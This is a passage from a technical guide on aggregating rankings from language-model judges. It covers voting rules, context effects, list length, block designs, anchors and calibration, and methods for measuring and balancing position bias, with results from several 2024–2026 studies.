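| Bradley-Terry | B | wins, allowing for opponents' strength | cycles and unusual results for single pairs |
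| Plackett-Luce | B | the sequence of choices on each ballot | anything that one weight per candidate can't express |

None of the five methods can show how good a candidate is in absolute terms. The strengths from the last two models describe only how often one candidate beats another, though they can look like quality scores.

### Six methods on the same 15,000 ballots

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether a language model reflects public values better if the people who supply its training preferences represent the population. They compared five versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Base had no further training, and Full PRISM was trained on the preferences of everyone in PRISM, a data set of human preferences. US-Rep used a subset of people chosen to represent the United States, and Hard Panel used 145 people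 drawn by lottery to match US demographics. Soft Panel used everyone but weighted each person's preferences by their chance of selection in that lottery.

GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions from 75 principles that a representative group of Americans had helped draw up. It then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, with the answers shuffled each time. Sana and colleagues combined the 15,000 ballots with Borda, Copeland, Kemeny-Young, Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce and the Mallows model. The Mallows model assumes that a ballot is less likely the more pairs it orders differently from a central ranking.

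All six methods gave the same order:

| Model | Mean Borda score | Bradley-Terry strength | Plackett-Luce strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 2.459 | 0.384 | 0.375 |
| US-Rep | 2.118 | 0.102 | 0.113 |
| Soft Panel | 2.006 | 0.017 | 0.071 |
| Full PRISM | 1.930 | −0.070 | 0.026 |
| Base | 1.488 | −0.432 | −0.584 |

Some of the six methods must give the same ranking, so they provide fewer than six independent checks. Sana and colleagues use the name Copeland for each model's wins minus losses over all ballots, without first finding the majority for each pair. With five models and 15,000 ballots, that score equals 30,000 times the mean Borda score, minus 60,000, so it must give the Borda order. The central ranking of the Mallows model is the Kemeny-Young ranking by definition. Bradley-Terry would also give the Borda order if fitted to all the ballots, but its 30,000 comparisons suggest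 that Sana and colleagues used one majority result per pair and question.

The agreement between Borda and Kemeny-Young still shows that the order doesn't depend on whether one counts places or pairwise disagreements. Kemeny-Young also gave the same order in all 1,000 resamples, and in 94% of resamples when Sana and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1-billion-parameter models.

The sizes of the gaps differ more between methods than the order does. The gap between Full PRISM and Base is about 1.3 times the gap between Hard Panel and US-Rep under Bradley-Terry, and about 2.3 times under Plackett-Luce. Even when the methods give the same order, the difference can be very small. Soft Panel beat Full PRISM on only 52.0% of ballots (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%).

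Agreement between counting methods does not show whether the ballots are right. If GPT-5.2 favours a style that one version has, that version will gain under all six methods. GPT-5.2 also wrote the questions, so a second judge would have been a stronger test than a seventh counting method. Agreement also does not show whether the result would hold for another panel, because Sana and colleagues trained Hard Panel on a single draw of the lottery. Their intervals for the scores are probably too narrow, because they resampled individual ballots instead of whole questions.

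### Models ranking one another

*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares counting rules against a human reference, the models' order on Chatbot Arena. Three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models each ranked all six models' anonymous answers, including their own. Gao and colleagues combined the six ballots for each question and correlated the result with the Arena order.

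The table shows the average correlation over questions in three data sets: general questions written by GPT-4, school maths problems (GSM8K) and Chinese exam questions (CEval). The Dodgson rule ranks a candidate higher the fewer swaps of neighbours on the ballots it needs to become a Condorcet winner.

| Method | General | Maths | Chinese exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny-Young | 0.367 | 0.695 | 0.365 |
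| Kendall | 0.345 | 0.678 | 0.335 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.665 | 0.326 |
| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.659 | 0.351 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.670 | 0.321 |
| Best single judge | 0.313 | 0.645 | 0.376 |

Kemeny-Young leads the other rules in this table by a small margin, and Gao and colleagues conclude that it works best. The method they call Kendall is mathematically the same as Kemeny-Young when every ballot is complete, yet the two differ by 0.022 on the general questions. Gao and colleagues explain that Kemeny-Young can use incomplete ballots, while Kendall discards them. Kemeny-Young's lead over Copeland is similar, at 0.025, so it may come as much from missing data and ties as from the rule itself.

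The correlations also vary widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 0.54 for Kemeny-Young on the general set. When Gao and colleagues measured agreement on that set with Kendall's τ, Dodgson scored slightly higher than Kemeny-Young (0.370 against 0.362). On the Chinese exams, the best single judge had a higher average correlation than any of the rules.

Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places, did much worse, with −0.151 on the general questions. With six ballots and six candidates, several candidates may have no first places, so much of the order depends on how the program breaks ties. The rule can also eliminate a strong candidate early. In an example from Saari, all 100 voters rank the same actor second. That actor beats each rival on a majority of ballots but is eliminated first.

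Some of the published numbers are wrong. The average for instant-runoff voting on the maths problems is listed as 0.569, but it can be at most 0.46 given the quartiles next to it. In a worked example with the ballots A > B > C, B > A > C and C > A > B, Gao and colleagues give B > A > C as the Kemeny-Young ranking. The correct ranking is A > B > C, which has three pairwise disagreements with the ballots, while B > A > C has four.

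The human reference, Chatbot Arena, is also a poor fit for single questions because it ranks models overall. A judge therefore loses credit for correctly preferring a weaker model's answer to a particular question. The comparison makes more sense over a whole data set. Gao and colleagues averaged the Kemeny-Young ranks over all questions, which is effectively a Borda count in the final step. The resulting ranking matched the human order for 14 of the 15 pairs of models on the maths problems and 11 of the 15 on the Chinese exams.

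Combining ballots also reduced the effect of models favouring themselves, though unevenly. On the general questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave itself an average rank of 3.02, while the other models gave it 3.93. Excluding the ranks that models gave themselves changed its average Kemeny-Young rank by only 0.04. The newest GPT-4o had a smaller gap, with 2.52 from itself and 2.93 from the others, but its Kemeny-Young rank changed by 0.31. In a plain average of six ballots, a model's own ballot has a weight of one sixth, so including it would have moved Haiku's rank by about 0.15 and GPT-4o's by about 0.07.

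## Choosing how many candidates to rank together, and which ones

Adding C to a ballot can change the result for A and B even if the judge still orders them the same way, as when systems E and F reversed a Borda result. It can also change how the judge orders A and B, and recounting the points without C doesn't undo that change.

### When a third candidate changes the order of two others

To test for such a context effect, the evaluator has the judge rank A and B alone on each prompt, then rank them together with C, and counts the prompts on which A and B change places. Judges also change their verdicts between identical calls, so the evaluator needs to repeat the two-candidate ranking too. If A and B change places on 12% of prompts when C is added and on 8% when the two-candidate ranking is repeated, only the extra 4 percentage points are evidence that C matters.

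If half the reversals favour A and half favour B, they mostly cancel over many prompts, but if nearly all favour B, adding C has biased the comparison.

The most careful measurement of this kind concerns classification, not the judging of answers. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tests Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each label in a list. Jev was first given the correct label for a text and the strongest wrong label, and then a third label was added. On customer messages to a bank, its top choice changed for 5–6% of messages with most kinds of third label, and for 15% when the third label paraphrased the wrong one. Some of these changes were due to random variation, and in others the paraphrase itself may have become the top choice.

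Rajput and colleagues ran every set of labels twice to separate systematic shifts from random variation. On texts where both labels were plausible, the typical systematic shift in the log-odds between them was 0.20 to 0.52, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for random variation. If two labels start out equally likely, a shift of 0.20 moves them to 55% and 45%, and a shift of 0.52 moves them to 63% and 37%. The shift grew with the number of labels and reached about 1 with 255 labels. Asking a separate yes/no question about each label almost eliminated the effect, but the model then picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often.

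It is hard to predict which candidate will benefit when another is added. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), two language models became more likely to choose applicant A over applicant B after the addition of a third who was clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. Psychologists call this the decoy effect, and *Instructed to Bias* (2023) had already tested language models for it. Rajput and colleagues found the opposite pattern: adding a label similar to the wrong one took probability away from the wrong one. A developer who enters a weakened copy of its own model might therefore gain or lose from the judge's reaction, separately from any effect on how Borda points are counted.

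*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the judging of answers. It had a judge score search documents in groups of ten, and kept middling documents out of groups with outstanding ones because the comparison would have lowered the middling documents' scores. No one seems to have published reversal counts for judges that rank chatbot answers, so an evaluator who depends on long lists should run the test.

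### Candidates that are hard to rank

A judge may do worse on one set of candidates than another even without any context effect. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt 15,336 exam and reasoning questions many times each, and a judge ranked samples of the solutions. On questions the model rarely got right, the judge put a correct solution above a wrong one less than half the time. Its accuracy rose steeply as correct solutions became more common.

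That could mean that seeing mostly wrong answers misleads a judge. To check, Ji and colleagues gave the judge exactly two correct and six wrong solutions for every question, and the pattern persisted. The judge's accuracy was halfway between chance and its highest level on questions that the model got right about 12% of the time, compared with 15% when the mix varied. The main cause was therefore the questions themselves, since hard questions tend to produce wrong solutions that are difficult to tell from correct ones.

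Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that automatic rankings of whole systems also become much less accurate when the systems perform similarly. An evaluator should therefore test the judge on candidates as close in quality as the ones it will rank.

### List length

Ranking three candidates together gives 3 pairwise results, ranking ten gives 45, and ranking twenty gives 190. Longer lists therefore give more comparisons per output the judge reads, as long as the judge can still rank them accurately.

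Most of the evidence on this comes from search, where a language model reorders passages that a simpler program has found. The usual measure is nDCG@10, which compares the top ten results with human relevance grades and gives more weight to higher places. Multiplied by 100, the score for the best possible order is 100. *Sliding Windows Are Not the End* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared ranking 100 passages in one list with ranking them in overlapping lists of 20. *JointRank* (Dedov, 2025) shuffled 1,000 passages and compared ranking them in one list with ranking them in blocks of 100.

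| Study | Model | Passages | One list | Shorter lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 100 | 40.1 | 45.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 | 50.8 | 53.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral 7B, trained to rank | 100 | 52.6 | 50.5 |
| Dedov | GPT-4.1-mini | 1,000 | 57.7 | 70.9 |

Shorter lists gave better results unless the model had special training. In the first study, which tested two models without that training, the stronger model's performance dropped less on the long list. In Dedov's test, ranking all the passages in a single list used 91,000 input tokens and took 21 seconds. Ranking them in blocks used 284,000 because each passage appeared in three blocks, but it took only 8 seconds because the calls ran at the same time.

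Newer models handle long lists better. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed nine open models all 100 passages, asked only for the best and the worst, removed those two and repeated. The average nDCG@10 was 62.7, compared with 66.7 for a sorting method that showed three passages at a time. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 1.1 points, and a 14-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the full list. However, the full-list method used 255,000 tokens per search, compared with 69,000 for the sorting method. That comparison is a little unfair to the full-list method because it produced a complete ranking, while the sorting method stopped at the top ten.

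Lists can also be too short. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared list lengths on only 93 searches. Lists of 10 scored 40.5 and lists of 5 scored 35.5, and the shorter lists took twice as long because they needed four calls in a row instead of two. Dedov got the reverse result with longer documents. Blocks of 10, with each document in two blocks, averaged 51.4, while blocks of 20, with each document in four, averaged 49.9 even though they required twice as much reading.

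Long lists also produce more unusable replies. In *RLPO* (2026), a model trained to rank product reviews did much worse with lists of 20 and 30 reviews, and with 50 it often left some out. Pointwise scoring didn't have this problem. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 27 of 873 ranking calls (3.1%) returned no usable label. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reports that position bias also increases with the number of answers.

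No study here establishes a best list length for ranking chatbot answers, which are often several times longer than search passages. The number of tokens probably matters as well as the number of candidates. An evaluator can find a workable list length by ranking outputs with a known order in lists of, say, 3, 5 and 10, and recording accuracy, unusable replies and cost. Each list length should get the same total reading budget, because comparing single calls would favour long lists on cost and short lists on accuracy.

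### Splitting a large set to find the best few

The classic method for ranking a set too large for one list is the sliding window, which RankGPT popularised in 2023. Suppose a search engine has put 100 passages in a rough order. The judge reorders the passages in places 81 to 100, then those in places 71 to 90, and continues upwards until it reaches places 1 to 20. This takes nine calls. A passage that starts in last place can reach the top ten if it finishes in the upper half of every window.

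A judge that made no mistakes would rank the top ten correctly, but not necessarily the rest. In practice, *Rank-without-GPT* (2023) found that many relevant passages moved up within one or two windows and then got "trapped". The calls must also run one after another, and the overlap between windows uses more tokens. *Likert or Not* (2025) reports that its listwise methods use about 3.4 times as many tokens as pointwise scoring.

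Tournament methods are faster because the judge ranks several groups at the same time. The best few from each group go into a final list, so good candidates can be eliminated if too many of them are in one group. If each group of 20 sends four candidates to the final list and the ten best are all in one group, six of those ten are eliminated.

Clavié, Shandilya and colleagues (2026), in *Deal With It*, reduce this risk by dealing out the candidates like cards. With five groups, the first group gets places 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the second gets 2, 7, 12 and so on. Each group then has exactly four of the first 20 candidates, so all 20 can reach the final. They prove that, under a simple model of the search engine, no other split into groups with equal quotas loses fewer of the ten best on average. They tested the method, DealRank, with Gemini 3 Flash on ten search data sets and timed it on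 a smaller model:

| Method | Calls | Calls in sequence | Tokens | Seconds | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 9 | 9 | 46,100 | 10.6 | 57.9 |
| Five groups of neighbours, then a final | 6 | 2 | 30,800 | 2.9 | 54.9 |
| Five random groups, then a final | 6 | 2 | 30,900 | 2.9 | 57.4 |
| Five dealt groups, then a final | 6 | 2 | 30,900 | 2.9 | 57.6 |

Only the groups of neighbours did clearly worse. Dealing candidates into groups requires a rough initial order, which a developer choosing among 100 drafts could get from quick pointwise scores. Without that order, random groups are a reasonable substitute, at least when four candidates from each group advance.

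### Splitting a set so that every pair meets

A tournament suits a developer who wants one good draft. It suits a leaderboard less well, because most systems would leave after one list and their places would depend on who was in their group. A balanced incomplete block design avoids this by having every pair of candidates meet equally often. Seven systems fit into seven lists of three, with each pair meeting exactly once. There are several ways to do it, and two of them are as follows:

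| List | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D | A, C, D |
| 2 | B, C, E | B, D, E |
| 3 | C, D, F | C, E, F |
| 4 | D, E, G | D, F, G |
| 5 | E, F, A | E, G, A |
| 6 | F, G, B | F, A, B |
| 7 | G, A, C | G, B, C |

Each system appears in three lists, with two different rivals each time, so it is compared with all six. Its Borda points from the three lists add up to the total it would get on a single list of seven. If the true order is alphabetical and the judge makes no mistakes, the totals are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

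One design ranks seven candidates in seven short lists, which takes seven calls and requires the judge to read 21 outputs. A single list of all seven takes one call and 7 outputs, while comparing every pair once takes 21 calls and 42 outputs. The short lists can also reveal cycles that a single list would hide, such as A beating B in list 1, B beating C in list 2 and C beating A in list 7.

Running both designs tests for context effects, because each pair is ranked with a different third system in each design. A and B are ranked with D in the first and with F in the second. The evaluator can count how many of the 21 pairs change order between the designs, then repeat the first design to see how many change by chance. One prompt is far too few for this comparison, but the counts can be summed over a test set.

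Such designs exist only for some numbers. With eight systems in lists of three, for example, each system meets two rivals per list, so it can't meet all seven exactly once. Comparing every pair in a large set also takes many calls. Dedov's alternative for 100 candidates is to arrange them in a 10 by 10 grid and rank each row and each column. This takes 20 calls and compares only 18% of pairs directly, but the remaining pairs are linked through other candidates.

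The gaps make the combined ranking less accurate, even when the judge makes no mistakes. Dedov simulated a judge that ranked every block perfectly, and the combined ranking still scored only 76 on nDCG@10 with PageRank, which gives a candidate more credit for beating candidates that themselves do well. Average win rates scored 68. Choosing the blocks at random, with no guarantee that each candidate appears equally often, reduced the best result to 62.

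### Pooling lists of different lengths

The evaluator can't simply add up Borda points from lists of different lengths. First place out of three earns 2 points and third place out of seven earns 4, even though the first-place candidate beat every rival and the third-place one lost to two. Dividing each score by the number of rivals gives the share beaten, here 1 and 0.67, which removes the effect of length.

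The normalised score doesn't account for the strength of the rivals. Suppose X always comes first against two weak systems, and Y always comes third of seven, behind two excellent ones. X has the higher normalised score, but Y may well be better. The balanced design avoids this problem because X and Y face the same rivals equally often.

Averaging normalised scores also gives a short list as much weight as a long one. If a system beats both rivals in a list of three and two of its six rivals in a list of seven, its normalised scores average 0.67, but it has beaten only half of the eight rivals it met. Which figure is better depends on whether each list or each comparison should count equally.

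Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce can adjust for the strength of the other candidates in each list, provided the lists overlap. If A, B and C are ranked only against each other, and so are D, E and F, no method can compare the two groups from their rankings. Putting A in both groups links them, but the comparison then depends entirely on how the judge ranks A.

Long lists can also have too much influence on a Bradley-Terry fit if each pair counts as a separate result. The scores for ten documents determine 45 pairwise preferences, but only nine of the score differences are independent. Schmidt and colleagues therefore give each pair a weight of 2/10, so the 45 pairs count as nine.

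### Anchors

An anchor is a candidate of known quality that the evaluator adds to the list. In the earlier example of four systems tested before and after an improvement, the rankings showed only that A and B had swapped places. Suppose each list also contains an answer with a quality of 4.5, just below the pass mark of 5. An accurate judge would return these lists:

| Round | Ranking |
|---|---|
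| 1 | anchor, A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, A, C, anchor, D |

The lists now show that every system failed in round 1 and that three passed in round 2, but not by how much. Anchors at 3, 5 and 7 would place each answer in one of four bands, but they would make the list longer.

The anchor has to answer the same prompt as the candidates, and someone has to know how good it is. It can also cause its own context effect. Using the same anchors for a given prompt in every round makes that effect more consistent, but doesn't remove it.

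#### LINKAGE

In *LINKAGE*, an early method built on anchors, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) gave a judge a list of reference answers, sorted from best to worst, and asked where a new answer belonged. For one data set, they used four reference passages with human grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0. For the other, ANTIQUE, a set of questions from Yahoo! Answers, they used eight references, two for each grade.

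The table gives the Spearman correlation with human grades when the prompt contained no worked examples. The pairwise method compared each answer with one reference at a time.

| Judge | Data | Scores | Scores, with references shown | Pairwise | LINKAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | ANTIQUE | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | Search passages | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | ANTIQUE | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
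| GPT-3.5 | Search passages | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

LINKAGE helped the weaker judge considerably on one data set. Elsewhere, much of the benefit came from seeing the references, which also improved ordinary scoring of search passages. Yang and colleagues repeated the last comparison with other random references and worked examples for LINKAGE. LINKAGE had the higher average over three runs, but only because one run of ordinary scoring reached just 0.28, compared with 0.43 and 0.45 in the other two.

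The best choice of references is also unclear. Yang and colleagues recommend an equal number from each grade, but when they compared four mixes on ANTIQUE, the equal mix of eight references did worst.

LINKAGE restores absolute level only roughly. Four references give five possible places, and a place shows an answer's level only if the judge compares the answer with the references correctly. In one of the published examples, about Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, people gave two answers grades of 0 and 2 out of 3. LINKAGE correctly put the answer graded 0 last, but it put the other too high, above a reference with the top grade. The correlations in the table wouldn't reveal this kind of error, because they measure only order, and the two answers were in the right order.

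If there are no graded answers, language models can write the references. Correlations with human grades stayed about as high with these references, but an "average" reference may be better on one question than on another, so levels might not be comparable between questions.

#### Rubric-Calibrated Preferences

Schmidt and colleagues published a method in September 2026 that uses fixed criteria instead of reference answers. A judge first compares search documents in groups of ten, and these comparisons are used to fit a Bradley-Terry strength θ to each document. The strengths have no common zero, so a 2 on one search can't be compared with a 2 on another. For every search, the judge then answers the same five yes/no questions about each document, from whether it is on topic to whether it treats the topic in depth.

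A statistical model from educational testing combines the two. For search j, the probability that document i meets criterion c is

σ(γ_c(τ_j θ_i + α_j − β_c)).

Here β_c is the difficulty of the criterion, and γ_c is how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. Both are the same for all searches. Each search has its own α_j, which moves all its strengths up or down, and τ_j, which stretches or compresses them. The calibrated score is τ_j θ_i + α_j. Because τ_j is positive, calibration never changes the order of documents within a search.

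Suppose the best document in each of two searches has a strength of 2, and τ is 1 for both searches. If α is 0 for search A and −3 for search B, the documents' calibrated scores are 2 and −1. In one of the fits, the criterion "directly answers the question" had a difficulty of 0.71 and a sharpness of 1.16. With those values, the document from search A has an 82% chance of meeting the criterion and the one from search B has a 12% chance, although each ranked first in its own search.

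To check the scores, 46 paid annotators graded documents without seeing the judge's results. The correlation between a search's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 before calibration to 0.795 after. This is much better evidence of absolute level than LINKAGE offers, because it compares scores across searches.

However, the level of the calibrated scores comes entirely from the yes/no answers, so if the judge is too generous about what counts as a direct answer, every document's score will be too high. The annotators' questions also resembled the criteria, and neither the annotators nor the judge checked whether the documents were factually correct. The rankings add finer distinctions between documents that meet the same criteria.

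Scores are comparable only within one fit. New documents need new judgements and a new fit, which can change the old scores, so a developer can't simply add a new system to a finished table. In one test with an average of 287 passages per search, the method cost $3.72 per search. Using about half the judgements reduced the cost to $1.87 and produced almost the same final ranking of systems. Schmidt and colleagues suggest using the method for chatbot comparisons as well, but they tested it only on search documents.

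## Controlling for the order in which candidates are shown

A candidate's rank can depend on its position in the prompt and on the other candidates listed. Shuffling the candidates stops this position bias from always favouring the same system, but the ranking for a single prompt can still depend heavily on the order.

### Measuring position bias

To measure position bias, the evaluator must randomize the order of the candidates on each ballot. Otherwise a slot may do well only because the best system is usually in it. With n candidates, a judge without position bias ranks each slot first on about 1/n of the ballots. With five answers per ballot, Sana and colleagues found shares from 17.9% to 22.4%, close to the expected 20%.

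A second measure is the correlation between a candidate's slot and its rank, which was 0.047 in the same test. It is 1 if the judge returns the candidates in the order it read them and 0 if there is no overall trend. It can miss a preference for both ends of the list. If the average ranks for the four slots are 2, 3, 3 and 2, the correlation is 0, even though candidates at either end rank one place higher on average than those in the middle.

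Neither measure captures how much a ranking changes when the candidates are shown in a different order. A judge that ranked at random would put every slot first equally often, but its ballots for the same prompt would be unrelated. The evaluator therefore also needs to present the same candidates in several orders and compare the ballots. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) does this by averaging Kendall's τ over all pairs of ballots.

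*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) tested three small models on ranking films and books in lists of 25, using 20 random orders per list. One method for correcting position bias evened out how often the item in each slot reached the top five. But when a 3-billion-parameter Llama ranked films with this method, the average τ between its rankings was only 0.12, compared with 0.64 when it ranked them without correction.

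Pairwise judges show a similar gap. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first answer only modestly on average, but their verdicts stayed the same after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) required judges to pick a winner. Swapping the two summaries changed the verdict in 24% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. As in the test for context effects, repeating the calls without swapping would show how much of this inconsistency is random.

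Better models tend to have less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that the share of verdicts for the first answer differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions and concluded that models that reason at length before answering have almost no position bias.

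That may not carry over to judging, because a multiple-choice question has one right answer, while a judge often has to choose between two good answers. *Reliability without Validity* predicted that three reasoning judges would each deviate by less than 5 points, but only one did. An evaluator should measure the bias of the specific judge and prompt they use.

### Fixed orders, shuffles and rotations

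Some systems still use a fixed order. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes one that makes up to 29 attempts at a visual puzzle. GPT-5.2 then reads all the attempts in one prompt three times, picking the best two each time. A first choice earns 2 points and a second choice earns 1.

Land reports that the attempts stayed in the same order for all three runs. Using three runs reduces random variation, but if the judge favours the first few attempts, it does so in every run. Shuffling the attempts between runs would have required no extra calls. The system still solved 72.9% of the puzzles in the official test, the highest verified score at the time, so a judge can be useful even with a fixed order.

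Over many prompts, random shuffling puts every system in each position about equally often, but a few shuffles for a single prompt can be uneven. With four candidates and four shuffles, a given candidate has a 32% chance of never being shown first.

Rotation fixes this by moving the first candidate to the end each time:

ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC.

Each candidate now appears once in every slot. However, A comes before B in three of the four orders, and the same is true of B before C, C before D, and D before A.

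Suppose A and B are equally good, and both are clearly better than C and D. The judge always puts A and B in the top two places, with whichever it read first on top. Over the four rotations, A comes first on three ballots and B on one, so A wins by 11 Borda points to 9. The rotations show each candidate once in each position, but they show A before B three times out of four.

Adding the reverse of each rotation (DCBA, ADCB, BADC and CBAD) solves the problem. A comes before B in one of these, which makes four of the eight orders overall. The same holds for every other pair, and in the example A and B then tie.

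With an even number of candidates, it is possible to balance both slots and pairs without doubling the number of calls. For four candidates, one such set is

ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB.

A Williams square for four candidates consists of two orders and their reversals. It balances both the position of each candidate and which candidate comes just before it. With an odd number of candidates, this kind of design needs twice as many orders as candidates, so five candidates need ten orders.

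| Design for four candidates | Calls | Times each candidate is in each slot | Times A comes before B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, repeated | 4 | 4 in one slot, 0 in the others | 4 |
| Random shuffles | 4 | 1 on average | 2 on average |
| Rotations | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Rotations and reversals | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Williams square | 4 | 1 | 2 |

*Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) compared such designs on 500 prompts with four answers each. Five judge models gave a probability that each answer was the best, with the answers shown in all 24 possible orders. For each design, Yuan and Yuan measured how far the average over its four orders was from the average over all 24. The table gives the expected squared error as a percentage of the error from a single random order.

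| Judge | Four random orders | Two random orders and their reversals | Rotations | Williams square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21.7 | 16.2 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.7 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 21.7 | 21.4 | 10.8 | 5.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.7 | 13.0 | 8.7 | 5.0 |

The Williams square was best for every judge and used the same amount of compute as rotation. But most of the improvement in accuracy came from using several orders instead of one. Llama picked the best answer 49.1% of the time with one order, 61.9% with rotations and 62.0% with the square. For Qwen, the figures were 83.9%, 86.8% and 87.8%.

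Yuan and Yuan also proved that a test using the same orders as a design misses exactly the variation that the design fails to average out. For Qwen, comparing only rotations would miss about 10% of the variation due to order. An evaluator who averages over rotations should therefore check the result with at least one reversed order.

Rotations are another reason to change which letter each system gets from prompt to prompt. If the letters were fixed, rotations would favour system A over system B every time. Assigning them at random for each prompt means the imbalance adds noise but no consistent bias.

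### Choosing the number of shuffles

If the evaluator uses m different random orders of n candidates, the squared error that remains, as a share of the error from one order, is

(n! − m) / (m(n! − 1)).

With four candidates, averaging over two different orders chosen at random leaves 48% of the order-related variance of a single order. Four orders leave 22%, and eight leave 9%. For longer lists, the share left after m orders is close to 1/m, so halving the typical error takes four times as many ballots.

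The best number of ballots per prompt depends on the purpose. When comparing systems over many prompts, adding prompts usually reduces the error more than reshuffling the candidates on the same prompts. Suppose A's lead over B has a standard deviation of 1 point between prompts, and the candidate order adds variation with a standard deviation of 1 point to each ballot. With one ballot on each of 100 prompts, the standard error of the average lead is √(2/100), or 0.14. Collecting four ballots per prompt reduces it to 0.11, while using the same 400 calls on 400 prompts reduces it to 0.07.

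Choosing the best draft for a single prompt is different, because there are no other prompts to average over. In the test by Bito and colleagues, combining rankings from three shuffles with a Borda count made the Llama model's film rankings more stable, raising the average τ between repeated rankings from 0.64 to 0.75. Accuracy hardly changed, with a relevant film in the top five of 55.6% of lists before and 54.8% after.

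A practical approach is to start with one random order and its reverse, then add more pairs of orders for prompts where the choice is still in doubt.

Averages can hide the remaining disagreement. A candidate ranked second on all four ballots has a mean rank of 2, and so does one ranked first, third, first and third. The judge ranks the former consistently, but the latter's rank may depend mostly on the order in which the candidates were shown. Readers can tell which results to trust if they are given the average τ between ballots or the spread of each candidate's ranks.

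### Estimating the position effect

Instead of only averaging over orders, an evaluator can estimate the judge's position bias as part of a statistical model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, extend the Bradley-Terry model in this way for pairwise comparisons. Leaving out two further terms, for length and for answers from the judge's own model family, the probability that the first answer wins is

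σ(γ(s₁ − s₂) + β),

where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the systems that wrote the two answers. The judge's sensitivity, γ, measures how strongly it responds to differences in quality, and β measures its preference for the first slot.

Averaging both orders removes the preference for a slot but makes the judge look less sensitive than it is. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, so β is about 2.2. Suppose also that its sensitivity is 1 and that answer A is better than B by 1 unit. The judge prefers A 96% of the time when A comes first and 23% of the time when A comes second, for an average of 60%. The average still favours A, but a judge with the same sensitivity and no position bias would prefer A 73% of the time.

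When answers are close in quality, the apparent sensitivity is multiplied by about 1 − D², where D is the share of wins for the first slot minus the share for the second when the answers are equally good. Here D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the factor is 0.36.

Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on new questions with 15 judges. Predicted and observed shrinkage correlated at 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Including position also reduced prediction error (log loss) by 14% to 23% on four data sets. On MT-Bench, it moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place, which matched human votes, although this was a single swap among six systems.

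This matters when an evaluator combines several judges and gives less weight to the less sensitive ones or drops them. A judge with strong position bias may tell answers apart well once the model allows for the bias, but it is still inefficient. In the example, a single verdict on two nearly equal answers carries 36% as much information about which is better as one from an equally sensitive judge without position bias.

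OSCAR works on pairs. A version for listwise ballots would need a separate effect for each position, and perhaps for the relative order of the candidates.

### Why other biases are harder to correct

An evaluator can estimate position bias because the same two answers can be shown in either order without changing their quality. Length can't be varied this way because a given answer has only one length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can't separate a judge's preference for such a feature from the quality of the answers.

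Suppose A is long and B is short, and the judge prefers A by 1 unit after averaging both orders. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| A's quality minus B's | Bonus for length | Judge's preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 |

Adding more answers doesn't help estimate the bonus for long answers. If the bonus is 1 unit larger than assumed and the true quality of every long answer is 1 unit lower, the predicted verdicts stay the same. In tests on 48 sets of answers, making 26 times as many comparisons provided no additional information about the bonus.

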